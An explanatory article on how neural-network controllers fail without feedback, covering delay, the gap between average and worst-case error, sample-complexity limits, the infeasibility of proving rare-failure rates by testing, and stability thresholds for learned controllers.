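# How Neural-Network Controllers Fail Without Feedback, and How the Damage Is Contained

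## Control with and without feedback, and the place of a trained network

A neural-network controller is a control rule that engineers fit to data instead of deriving it from a model of the machine it drives. Researchers have built such controllers for cars, aircraft, robots and industrial plant. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025) point out that a network can come close to optimal performance after training on existing or simulated data, where older methods need handcrafted rules or heavy optimisation. They also note that a small change in the input, from sensor noise for instance, sometimes produces an unexpected output. The harm this does depends largely on the system around the network, above all on whether something measures the result and corrects it in time.

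In control engineering, the plant is the physical system under control, such as an aircraft, a cooling system or a car. Its state is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as position, speed and temperature. A controller sends the plant commands (a rudder angle, a fan speed), and the state then changes in response to the command, the plant's own dynamics and any outside disturbance, like a gust of wind.

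In open-loop control, the commands do not depend on measurements of the result. For example, a boiler on a timer burns for an hour whether the house is cold or hot. A thermostat makes the boiler part of a closed-loop, or feedback, system, because the next command then depends on the room temperature. Feedforward control measures a disturbance and compensates before it takes effect. A feedforward heater might switch on when someone opens the front door, but if someone opens a window that has no sensor, the heater stays off and the house cools.

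Open-loop control is often a sensible choice. According to *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), it suits plants and surroundings that behave the same way every time, and manoeuvres too fast for any sensor to track. In many robots, a feedforward calculation supplies most of the command and feedback corrects the remaining error.

A system is stable if small disturbances die out or stay bounded. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion to Åström and Murray's control textbook, states the requirement as bounded disturbances producing bounded errors. Some plants are stable by themselves and others only under control, and how much harm a lack of feedback does depends on which kind the plant is.

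### A plant small enough to work by hand

Take a plant whose state is a single number:

x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k)

Here k is the time step, x is the plant's deviation from its target, and u is the command. Without control, any deviation grows by a factor of 1.1 at every step, so the plant is unstable.

Suppose an engineer computes fifty commands in advance, assuming the plant starts at zero, but it actually starts at 0.01. The plant receives the planned commands either way, so they cancel out of the difference between its planned and actual states. That difference grows by a tenth at each step and reaches 0.01 × 1.1^50, or about 1.17, even though nothing disturbed the plant and no part broke.

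If the command depends on the state, with u(k) = −0.6x(k), substituting gives x(k+1) = 0.5x(k). The error halves at every step, so an initial error of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.00001 after ten steps.

The contrast is starker when a steady push adds 0.01 to the state at every step. Under the fixed plan, the error reaches about 11.6 after fifty steps, while under feedback it settles at 0.02. Some error remains because this rule produces a command only in proportion to the error, and countering a constant push takes a constant command. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that climbs a slope at slightly less than its set speed for the same reason. The usual remedy is to add a term that accumulates past errors. Feedforward also helps, but it is not enough alone. If it cancels nine tenths of the push, the remaining tenth still drives the error to about 1.16 after fifty steps. With feedback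 added, the error settles at 0.002.

Most of this concern disappears if the plant is stable. With 0.9 in place of 1.1, the starting error of 0.01 decays to about 0.00005 in fifty steps without any measurement.

Feedback also has to be timely, however. If each measurement arrives two steps late, the command becomes u(k) = −0.6x(k−2). The rule then pushes in the direction that was right two steps earlier, and keeps pushing that way after the state has crossed zero. Starting from 0.01, the state is about −0.0126 by the seventh step, farther from zero than where it began. It then oscillates with a period of about eleven steps, and the swings grow by about 0.4 per cent a step, doubling in some 165 steps. The same rule halved the error with fresh measurements, but the delay makes it slightly unstable.

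With a gain (the multiplier on the measurement) of 0.3 instead of 0.6, the swings shrink by about 18 per cent a step, even with the two-step delay. But *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) proves, for the continuous-time version of this plant, that if deviations grow at a rate ρ, no gain keeps the plant stable once the delay reaches 1/ρ. Deviations in the example plant grow by a tenth per step, so the corresponding limit is ten steps. A controller can extend that limit by storing its past commands and using them with the old reading to predict the present state, but it then depends on the accuracy of its model of the plant.

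A delay therefore matters only relative to the speed of the plant. Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell and MIT, illustrated this with a broomstick in a 1989 lecture, published as Stein (2003). If all its mass is at the tip, an upright stick falls away from balance at a rate of √(g/L), where g is gravitational acceleration and L is the stick's length. The lean of a one-metre stick grows by a factor of about 2.7 every third of a second, which is slow enough for a person to manage. With a ten-centimetre stick, the lean grows by the same factor every tenth of a second, which is too fast for human reactions. If the plant is stable and fast, late measurements are merely useless. *The role of communication delays in the optimal control of spatially invariant systems* (2025) reports that feedback no longer helps once the delay is much longer than the plant's own timescale.

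Delay is also hard to eliminate because engineers often accept it in exchange for something else. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off in small four-rotor drones. The propellers shake the sensors, which would destabilise the controller, so designers filter the signal. Filtering adds delay, which also reduces stability.

Feedback also cannot correct an error in the measurement. If the sensor in the worked example reads 0.01 too high, the controller drives the plant to −0.012 and holds it there, while the reading shows −0.002. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot hand that controls its position very precisely but crushes a fragile object because nothing measures the contact force.

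### Where the network sits

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Most networks in this field are feedforward networks, meaning they have no internal loops. The name is unrelated to feedforward control, and a feedforward network can be the controller in a feedback loop.

Fink and colleagues distinguish three jobs for a network in a control system and illustrate most of them with projects at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. A network can model the plant, predicting the next state from the present state and a command, so that another algorithm can plan with it. It can also issue the commands itself. One CERN network imitates an optimising controller for a cooling tower, and another steers a particle beam. Or it can estimate quantities that no sensor measures directly, as a network for CERN's radiation monitors does. The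 effect of an error depends on the job. A network that issues a bad command disturbs the plant at once, but feedback may correct the damage at the next step. A network that estimates the state badly acts like the sensor with the offset, and the feedback loop holds the plant in the wrong state.

Engineers set the weights in one of two main ways. In supervised training, they collect inputs paired with correct outputs, such as states paired with the commands an expert gave in them. A program then adjusts the weights until the average gap between the network's output and the correct one is small. In reinforcement learning, the network sends commands to a plant, usually a simulated one, and receives a score for the results. The program then adjusts the weights to favour commands that score better over time.

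Both methods normally stop before the controller goes into service. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) observe that most AI systems so far have been static learned mappings, which always turn the same input into the same output. They treat reinforcement learning that continues during operation as the nearest counterpart to feedback control. A network in a feedback loop therefore responds to the plant at every step but does not ordinarily learn from it, so any errors in its rule remain.

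### Four meanings of "without feedback"

People who say that a learned controller works without feedback may mean any of four things, and the remedies differ.

1. Nothing measures the result at run time. This is open-loop control proper, the fifty commands computed in advance.
2. Training used recordings only. The network's own commands never moved a plant, real or simulated, so the data contain no examples of what follows from its mistakes. (Such mistakes can compound once the network is in charge.)
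3. Testing used recordings only. Someone compared the network's outputs with the recorded ones, and nobody ran the network and the plant together.
4. Nobody checks outcomes after deployment. The controller may correct the plant a hundred times a second while no person or program asks whether the plant is behaving as well as it did last month.

Placing a neural network inside a feedback loop addresses only the lack of measurement at run time. Developers may still train and test the network on recordings, then deploy it without monitoring.

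The example plant shows how badly that can end. Suppose the expert's rule is u = −0.6x and the engineer records it bringing the plant back from 0.01 over fifty steps. The state halves at each step, so nearly all the recorded states and commands are close to zero. Now suppose the fitted rule is u = −0.05x, a twelfth as strong. On the recording, its commands differ from the expert's by about 0.0002 on average and 0.0055 at worst, which would look excellent in a table of test results. But with the fitted rule in the loop, the plant follows x(k+1) = 1.05x(k), and a starting error of 0.01 grows past 0.11 in fifty steps, even though the controller receives a fresh and accurate measurement at every step.

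Fink and colleagues make the corresponding distinction in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check a system. A static check tests whether the network alone produces an acceptable output for every input in some range. A feedback-loop check has to cover whole sequences of states, because each output changes the next input. The tools for static checks do not in general work for feedback loops, and the reviewers cite feedback effects, delayed consequences and instability as reasons. The rule u = −0.05x would pass any static test that required only small commands in the right direction.

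The lack of checks after deployment is easy to underrate because run-time feedback can hide the need for them. Van Beers and colleagues tested drones while cutting away their propeller blades in stages. With 10 per cent of the blade gone, one drone followed almost the same path as an undamaged one because its controller compensated. At 15 per cent it occasionally lost control in demanding flight, and near 30 per cent it did so consistently. Anyone monitoring only the drone's path would have had little warning at 10 per cent.

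*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a forum post, takes the opposing view that closed-loop systems are the ones to fear. It argues that an open-loop system can carry out a plan but cannot improve itself, so a person has to step in to improve it and has a chance to exercise judgement. A closed-loop system can observe the results of its actions and change its own behaviour. The post therefore proposes limits on AI that modifies itself with no human in the process, and guesses that a moratorium would make people perhaps 20 per cent safer. It concedes that no real system is wholly open-loop and that two open-loop systems can combine into a closed one. One reply objects that process industries have run neural networks in closed loops since the mid-1990s, with fixed limits on how far and how fast the controller may adjust anything.

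Much of the disagreement arises because the same phrase is used for two different loops. In the first, a fixed rule such as u = −0.6x corrects the plant at every step. The post's main concern is the second, in which results change the rule itself. That concern is partly valid for learned controllers, because one tempting remedy for unchecked outcomes is to retrain the network automatically on its results in service. This would supply the missing feedback but remove the engineer from the process. Having people review the outcomes and decide whether to change the controller is slower, but it avoids most of the post's objection.

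### When damage is catastrophic

Feedback cannot rescue a plant from damage that is irreversible by the time a correction arrives. For the purposes of control, such damage is catastrophic, so whether damage is catastrophic depends on timing as well as size. A cold-storage room that drifts ten degrees overnight may be a nuisance or a total loss, depending on what is in it and when someone notices.

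Every real motor and valve has a limit on its commands, and with such a limit even the example plant has a point of no return. Let u lie between −0.05 and 0.05. At x = 0.5 the plant adds 0.05 to its own error at each step, and the strongest command just cancels that. Beyond 0.5 the error grows whatever the controller does. Under the fixed plan, the error grows from 0.01 to 0.498 after 41 steps and 0.548 after 42. Feedback that begins at step 41 can still bring the plant back, though very slowly at first, but no feedback rule can do so from step 42. Stein counted it among the basic facts about such systems that a loop with an unstable component is only locally stable.

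Van Beers and colleagues similarly define loss of control as instability from which a system can barely recover in time, or cannot recover at all. Their example is Sriwijaya Air flight 182, which crashed shortly after take-off in January 2021. By their account of the accident report, faults had built up in the aircraft, and its control systems overcompensated and reacted late.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls an irreparable error a "catastrophe" and notes that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. According to the paper, nearly all learning theory assumes that every error can be recovered from, because its algorithms in effect try every behaviour. The paper gives the example of a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward for ever and the other to low reward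 for ever. A learner can tell them apart by trial and error only if it risks the permanent low reward. This is a good reason to do reinforcement learning in simulation, but the real plant may then be the first on which the network's mistakes are permanent.

Irreparable errors also change how performance is measured. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) scores a learner by multiplying its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, instead of adding up rewards as the usual theory does. A controller that gets through each hour with probability 99.9 per cent has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand hours. The paper proves that, in general, a learner must either keep asking a mentor for help or face near-certain catastrophe. If the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn by standard methods, the requests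 can become steadily rarer. In an engineered plant, the mentor might be a human operator or a simpler fallback controller that takes over, and either one has to act while catastrophe can still be avoided.

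## Why a trained controller is accurate on average and not everywhere

How often an operator or a fallback controller has to step in depends on how often the network's command is badly wrong. Training controls this frequency only indirectly, by reducing the average error over a sample of situations, so a network with a very small average error can still be badly wrong in a few situations.

### What training minimises

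Let x_i be the state in the i-th of n training examples and u_i the expert's command. A loss function ℓ puts a number on the gap between u_i and the network's command f(x_i), often the square of the difference. Supervised training minimises the average loss:

E_n(f) = (1/n) [ℓ(f(x_1), u_1) + … + ℓ(f(x_n), u_n)]

The engineer ultimately wants a small expected loss, E(f), which is the same average taken over every situation the controller will meet, weighted by how often each occurs. Nobody can collect all those situations, so the engineer uses E_n(f) in place of E(f). In reinforcement learning, the score is usually also an average, taken over many runs.

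A controller can have a small average error and still make rare, large errors. For example, if its command is off by 0.001 on 99.99 per cent of inputs and by 1 on the rest, its mean error is 0.9999 × 0.001 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 0.0011. At ten independent decisions a second, the large error occurs once in 10,000 decisions, or about every 17 minutes.

A second controller that is off by 0.002 everywhere has nearly twice the mean error, but its maximum error is 500 times smaller, and most people would rather fly with it. Training on the mean error would favour the first controller, while training on the mean squared error would favour the second, which scores 0.000004 against 0.000101. But if the first controller made its large error on fewer than three inputs in a million, it would have the lower mean squared error too. At ten decisions a second, three in a million is about one large error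 every nine hours.

Assuming that decisions are independent is also optimistic. A real plant moves through neighbouring states, so large errors tend to come in bursts. Suppose the bad inputs form a single region and the plant spends five seconds there on each visit. The controller then gives fifty bad commands in a row, about once every 14 hours, and its mean error is still 0.0011. Feedback that can correct one bad command might not correct fifty in a row. *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang, 2021) reports simulations in which some networks with high test accuracy failed to stabilise the plant.

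### Three parts of the error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divide the remaining error according to where it comes from. Let f* be the best possible rule, f_F the best rule that the chosen family of networks can represent, f_n the member of that family that best fits the sample, and g_n the network that the training program actually returns. Then:

E(g_n) − E(f*) = [E(f_F) − E(f*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f_F)] + [E(g_n) − E(f_n)]

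The first bracket is the approximation error, the loss that arises because the network cannot represent every control rule. A network with too few units cannot follow a rule that bends sharply, however much data it gets. The second is the estimation error. Many different rules fit a finite sample about equally well, and the best-fitting rule is usually not the one that performs best in use. The third is the optimisation error, which arises because the training program stops before it reaches the best fit or settles on a worse one.

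These parts pull against each other. A larger family of networks lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error. More examples lower the estimation error but take longer to process, so with a fixed computing budget the optimiser gets less far. For rules that depend linearly on d adjustable weights, Bottou and Bousquet give a basic bound on the estimation error proportional to √(d/n), so halving the bound takes four times the data. (The bound improves to roughly d/n, with a logarithmic factor, when some rule in the family fits every example exactly.)

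Some training problems are limited by the number of examples, and others by computing time. Recordings of expert pilots are scarce, so a controller trained on them is likely to be short of examples. A simulator can produce examples for as long as the computer runs, so the limit there is computing time.

The split leaves out the loss of f*, which is above zero if the expert sometimes gives different commands in the same state. More importantly for safety, all three parts are averages over the same situations. An engineer could bring each close to zero and still have the controller that goes badly wrong every 17 minutes.

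### What convergence promises

The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent. At each step the program picks a random example (in practice, a small batch), computes how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss on it, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) gives this method the central role in large-scale learning and says that conventional gradient-based methods typically falter at that scale.

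The clearest guarantees apply to convex problems, in which the loss forms a single valley. Bottou and Bousquet show that, on these problems, the expected gap between the training loss and its minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, so getting ten times closer takes ten times as many steps. The leading term of their bound does not depend on the number of examples. They compared four gradient methods and concluded that the stochastic ones were the worst at minimising the training loss but gave the best results on new data, because each step takes so little computation that the program can process more examples in the same time.

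A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. For such problems, Kakade, in *Optimization for Big data*, counts the steps needed to reach an approximate stationary point, where the slope is nearly zero. That point may be at the lowest possible loss, but it may also be at a higher local minimum or in a flat region.

The problem can occur even in a single unit. The most common kind, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, outputs max(0, wx + b), so it keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose every input x lies between 0 and 1, and training starts from w = 1 and b = −2. The unit then outputs zero for every example, and a small change in w or b doesn't change that. Because the slope is exactly zero, gradient descent leaves w and b unchanged, and the unit never learns.

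In large networks, random starting weights are likely to leave some units inactive in this way. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2024) uses this to prove that, as ReLU networks grow, the probability that training misses the lowest possible loss tends to one. This holds for both plain stochastic gradient descent and popular variants such as Adam. The proof assumes that no network of the given size fits the data exactly, so it does not cover networks large enough to memorise their training set. The paper adds that training may still come close to the minimum, which would explain why it works so well in practice.

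Even if an optimiser reached the lowest possible training loss, it would only have minimised the average loss over the training sample. The error at any particular input would still have no guaranteed limit.

### Good networks exist, but training may not find them

People often cite the universal approximation theorem as a reason to trust neural networks with a task. Cybenko proved a version of it in 1989, as did Hornik, Stinchcombe and White. For any continuous control rule h on a closed and bounded range of states, and any tolerance ε above zero, some network f with a single hidden layer satisfies |f(x) − h(x)| < ε at every x in the range. This bounds that network's maximum error, which is the kind of guarantee a safety engineer would want.

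The theorem is easy to understand for a ReLU network with one input. Such a network can produce any line made of straight segments, and enough short segments will follow any continuous curve. For example, 56 equal segments follow sin(5x) between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. But placing those segments requires knowing the whole curve, and a training program has only its values at n points and must estimate the rest.

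The theorem therefore covers only the approximation error, not how much data it would take to identify the good network or whether gradient descent would reach it. *Mind The Gap* (2025) describes a case in which good weights exist, because a technique called neural compilation writes an algorithm directly into the network, but ordinary training fails to find them even for relatively simple problems. The compiled networks are sparse and can easily carry out long sequences of steps, while trained ones are often dense, and training finds shallow parallel methods more easily than deep sequential ones. These networks were tested on algorithms rather than control, but controllers are trained with the same optimisers.

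### How many samples it takes to be accurate everywhere

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, asked how much data any training method would need to guarantee a small maximum error. They made the problem easy in two respects. The rule to be learned is itself a ReLU network of known layout, so there is no approximation error, and the learner may use any algorithm at all, with unlimited computing time. For a maximum error of 1/1024, with d inputs, L layers of at most 3d units and weights no larger than c, the number of samples m must satisfy:

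m ≥ 2^d × c^(dL) × (3d)^(d(L−2))

With three inputs, three layers and weights up to 2, this comes to about 3 million samples. With six inputs it is about 570 trillion, which would take 18,000 years to collect at a thousand a second. In the paper's example, with fifteen inputs and seven layers, it exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. If the target were a small mean squared error instead, the samples needed would grow only polynomially with the number of inputs.

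The idea of the proof also explains why the maximum error can be large when the mean error is small. If the operating range is divided into 2m equal cells, at least half of them contain none of the learner's m samples, wherever those samples are placed. A ReLU network can output zero everywhere except for a narrow spike inside one of the empty cells. All m samples are then zero, just as they would be if the rule were zero everywhere, so no algorithm can distinguish the two cases. Whatever the algorithm returns will be wrong in one of them by at least half the height of the spike. But the spike covers at most 1/(2m) of the range, so it adds very little to the mean error. Choosing samples at random, or choosing each one based on the earlier ones, does not help. Deeper networks with larger weights can produce taller spikes, so they need more samples.

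Berner and colleagues saw the same pattern in ordinary training. They trained a network on 1,000 samples of a rapidly varying function of one variable. Its mean error was 0.0028, and its maximum error was 0.19, about 68 times larger. They then ran 8,640 experiments in which one network learned to copy another from between 100 and 100,000 samples. The maximum error stayed well above the mean, and for functions of one variable it seemed to level off as the number of samples grew. In the example they plotted, the largest errors came from spikes that fell between the samples.

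The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that every algorithm does badly on at least one network, but few engineers want a control rule with very narrow spikes. Berner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that prior knowledge can make the problem tractable. For example, if the rule is a polynomial in one variable of degree less than m, then m exact samples determine it.

Ruling out spikes helps a great deal, but the number of samples needed still grows with the number of inputs. Suppose every state variable runs from 0 to 1, and the correct command never changes by more than the largest change in any one of them. Copying the command from the nearest point on a grid with a spacing of 0.02 then keeps the error to at most 0.01. That takes 50 samples for one variable, 125,000 for three and 15.6 billion for six. The engineer also has to know that the correct command is this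 smooth. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, acknowledges that safety depends on a smoothness assumption like this, since nobody can collect data for every possible input.

*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) sharpens these limits for rules that a ReLU network with n weights can match everywhere to within n^(−α). However large α is, and so however well small networks can match the rule, no algorithm can guarantee that the maximum error falls faster than about N^(−1/d) with N samples, for a rule with d inputs. With polynomials and some other classical methods, the corresponding error does fall as about N^(−α). For a network with six inputs, a guaranteed tenfold reduction in the maximum error takes about a million times as many samples.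 The corresponding limit for the root-mean-square error would allow the same reduction with about 32 times as many. Grohs and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the limited information in a finite sample, not what networks can represent.

*Tight $L_\infty$ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (2026) shows the same gap in functions much simpler than neural networks, whose inputs are all yes or no. A number of samples that grows only logarithmically can be enough to approximate such a function in the mean-square sense. Recovering it everywhere takes about as many samples as the function has possible coefficients, even without noise. A function with 100 inputs and terms that combine at most three of them has 166,751 possible coefficients.

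A more hopeful result comes from Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*. Tanh networks use a smooth S-shaped curve where ReLU networks have a sharp corner. Suppose the true rule and the fitted one are both tanh networks with the same layout and P weights, from a bounded family that excludes degenerate cases such as duplicate units. Then 2P + 1 samples, at almost any choice of points, are enough to give:

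maximum error ≤ (ε + η)/δ

Here ε is the largest measurement error in the samples, η is the largest gap between the fitted network and the measurements, and δ is a positive constant. A network with six inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and one output has 1,313 weights, so 2,627 samples would be enough.

However, δ may be extremely small. If it were one millionth, fitting exact samples to within 0.001 would guarantee only a maximum error below 1,000. The spike argument fails for tanh networks because a tanh network with a spike cannot be exactly zero across a whole region, so the spike leaves a faint trace at almost any set of sample points. In exact arithmetic that trace is enough to detect the spike, but a real sensor or computer may round it away. Grohs and Trödler's earlier paper, *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (2026), showed that rounding brings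 back severe limits on what a learner can recover, up to sample sizes that can grow exponentially with depth. Their convergence proof also applies only to exact samples and to training that starts close to the right weights. The result is a good reason not to assume the ReLU bounds hold for all networks, but it does not yet give engineers a maximum error they can rely on.

### What a clean test record can show

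If training cannot bound the rare errors, the obvious alternative is to test for them. Suppose a controller fails each trial independently with probability p. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 0.05, so that any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. Taking logarithms:

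n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A controller that makes a large error on one input in 10,000 passes a test of 10,000 random inputs about 37 per cent of the time. To rule out an error that frequent, a tester needs 30,000 trials without a large error, which take 50 minutes at ten a second. If the errors come in bursts about 14 hours apart, successive trials are not independent, and the test takes about 42 hours.

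The same reasoning applies to failures per hour. After T hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/T. Civil aviation commonly aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

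Butler and Finelli also considered the standard reply, which is to run several independently written programs together. If two programs each fail in one hour out of 100,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in a thousand is common to both, they fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times more often than the target allows. Butler and Finelli argued that testers cannot show failures are this independent without doing the testing they are trying to avoid. Two networks trained on the same data seem even less likely to fail independently than two programs written by different teams.

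The target for cars is easier, but testing against it still takes hundreds of millions of miles. RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

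Testing requires far fewer miles if it counts more frequent events, such as injuries instead of deaths. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the figure Kalra and Paddock used, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. But a low injury rate is evidence of a low death rate only if the two rates are related for machines as they are for people, and that seems most doubtful for a controller with rare but extreme errors.

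These figures assume that the controller and the conditions stay the same. Retraining the network changes its weights, so strictly speaking the count starts over. The bound also applies only to conditions like those of the test, so distribution shift can invalidate it.

### Ways around the arithmetic

Simulation is the most direct way to get more hours. A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would simulate 3 billion hours in 125 days. However, the resulting bound applies only to the failure rate in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out the glare or the worn bearing that causes the real failure, more simulated hours will not reveal that failure.

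Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed. The tester samples dangerous situations more often than they occur in service, then weights each failure by the ratio of the situation's true frequency to its frequency in the test. Suppose a certain sensor fault occurs once in a million flight hours. After 3,000 trials with the fault present and no failures, the upper bound on the chance of failure during a fault is 0.001, so the bound on failures from this cause is one in a billion hours. Without importance sampling, the same bound would require 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. But the bound depends on the assumed frequency of the fault. If the fault occurs once in 100,000 hours, the same trials support a bound of only one in 100 million hours. The trials also don't cover causes that the tester did not think of.

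The National Academies recommend scenario-based development, which starts from a list of every situation the system should handle. For a car, the list would include turning right across a pedestrian crossing and merging onto an expressway, each in different weather. Engineers set an accuracy target for each scenario, with stricter targets where an error would do more harm, and collect enough data to meet it. A separate team then checks performance scenario by scenario. This prevents training from reducing accuracy in a rare scenario to raise it slightly in a common one.

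The testing required is extensive but feasible. Bounding the failure rate at 0.001 in each of 1,000 scenarios takes 3 million trials in total, all without a failure. For 95 per cent confidence that all 1,000 bounds hold simultaneously, each scenario needs about 9,900 such trials, or 9.9 million in total.

But the catalogue of scenarios has to be complete, and the trials within each scenario have to resemble what the system will meet in service. The National Academies accept that this is harder for a car than for a warehouse robot, whose surroundings are reasonably predictable. They suggest that several teams write requirements independently. Close agreement would be a good sign, although every team could still have missed the same scenario. The method also replaces one overall average with a thousand averages, one for each scenario, and a network can still fail on a rare input within a scenario.

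Mathematical proof requires no sampling and is sometimes practical for small control networks. According to the National Academies, existing methods for certifying robustness do not scale to large, deep networks, so verifying those networks has to rely on testing.

Two of the report's formal findings follow from these limits. In Finding 3-1, the report states that machine-learning components have significant error rates, partly because sensors give an incomplete picture of the surroundings and partly because the components are statistical by nature. Better training may reduce the second cause, but it cannot let a camera see around a corner. In Finding 3-8, which is more severe, the report concludes that current components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating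 conditions. It calls for redesigning them to maintain verified levels of accuracy throughout their operating domain.

These findings are the judgement of an expert committee rather than new measurements, but they are consistent with the mathematics. They do not show how to verify accuracy throughout a domain with many variables, which the sample bounds make impractical without strong assumptions about the rule.

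*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) draws on the same report and divides guaranteed performance into accuracy and consistency. A control network with fixed weights is normally consistent, since the same input always produces the same output. This is an advantage over a system that answers differently each time, because engineers can reproduce a bad command exactly and correct it once a test has found the input that causes it.

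The National Academies advise designers to set a component's accuracy target by weighing the cost of more data against the errors that would remain and the cost of handling them elsewhere in the system.

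## How a small control error becomes instability

How accurate a network has to be depends on how much command error the feedback loop around it can absorb. For the example plant, x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k), this takes only a little algebra. Suppose the network copies the rule u = −0.6x with an error e(k) that is never larger than d. Substituting gives:

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + e(k)

Each step halves the existing deviation and adds at most d. The errors from successive steps therefore add up to at most d + d/2 + d/4 + ... = 2d. Wherever the plant starts, it ends up within 2d of its target, so a command error of 0.001 leaves an offset of at most 0.002.

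This only works if the limit on the error holds wherever the plant goes. An engineer usually knows the limit only for deviations up to some size r. If d is no more than r/2, a plant inside that range stays there, because 0.5r + d is no more than r. If d is larger than r/2, a steady error of size d pushes the plant towards 2d, which is outside the range, where the engineer has no limit on the network's error.

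The rule u = −0.05x, which matched the expert's recording closely but let the plant diverge, fails this test. For deviations up to 0.01, the threshold is 0.005. The rule's maximum error was 0.0055, although its mean error was far below the threshold.

A controller that passes the test may still never settle. Suppose a network gives no command for deviations below 0.01 and copies the expert exactly for larger ones. Its maximum error is 0.006, which is harmless over any reasonably wide range. But a small deviation grows by a tenth at each step until it passes 0.01. The network's command then halves it, and it starts growing again. The plant cycles forever between about 0.005 and 0.011, within the guaranteed limit of 0.012.

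### The threshold for larger plants

Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues proved a similar result for plants with many state variables and smooth nonlinear dynamics. Their proof uses a Lyapunov function, W, which behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as a good controller returns the plant to the target.

Let |x| be the distance from the target, and suppose W always lies between k₁|x|² and k₂|x|². The good controller lowers W at a rate of at least k₃|x|². The slope of W is at most k₄|x|, and L measures how strongly the plant's motion responds to a change in the command. If the network's command is never off by more than δ, then:

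rate of change of W ≤ −k₃|x|² + k₄Lδ|x|

Far from the target, the first term is larger and W falls. Closer than k₄Lδ/k₃, the error may win and W may rise. The plant therefore ends up in a region around the target whose size is proportional to δ. That region has to fit inside the range r over which the limit on the error holds, which gives the threshold:

δ < θ × (k₃ / k₄L) × √(k₁/k₂) × r

Here θ is any number between 0 and 1. Values near 1 allow larger errors but guarantee only a slow return to the target. If the error is below the threshold, every trajectory that starts close enough to the target stays bounded and ends within a distance proportional to δ. The theorem guarantees nothing for larger errors, although the controller may still work. The threshold is low for plants that respond strongly to commands and for plants that even the good controller stabilises only weakly.

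In practice, nobody knows δ. Testers know only the largest error at the points they tested, and random tests can miss a larger one. If errors close to the maximum occur in only a millionth of the range, 66,060 random tests miss them all about 94 per cent of the time.

The problem gets worse as the number of state variables grows. With 64 variables, a region half as wide as the full range in every direction fills only about one part in 18 billion billion of the full range. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues therefore recommend using an optimisation program to search for the worst error instead of sampling at random.

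### An accurate network that loses control

The same 2021 paper reports a test of how often this matters in practice. The plant was a simulation based on Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow, modified to be unstable without control. Its state consisted of 64 numbers, and the controller issued two commands. The expert's examples were optimal trajectories that a numerical program computed from random starting states.

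The researchers trained networks on 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 trajectories. They trained each network design ten times at each size, with new trajectories and starting weights each time, for a total of 50 trained versions per design. All the networks had five hidden layers of 32 units. The researchers measured accuracy at 66,060 points from 400 separate trajectories, then had each network control the simulated plant from 100 starting states at the edge of the training region. They judged each controller by its worst run, reasoning that a controller that fails even once is unreliable.

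Plain networks needed high test accuracy before they could correct even tiny deviations near the target. More accurate networks were more stable on average, but some very accurate ones still failed. In one simulation, the plant followed the optimal path closely until about time 15 and then became unstable. The test points all lay on optimal trajectories, so test accuracy did not measure how the network would behave once its own errors had moved the plant off those trajectories.

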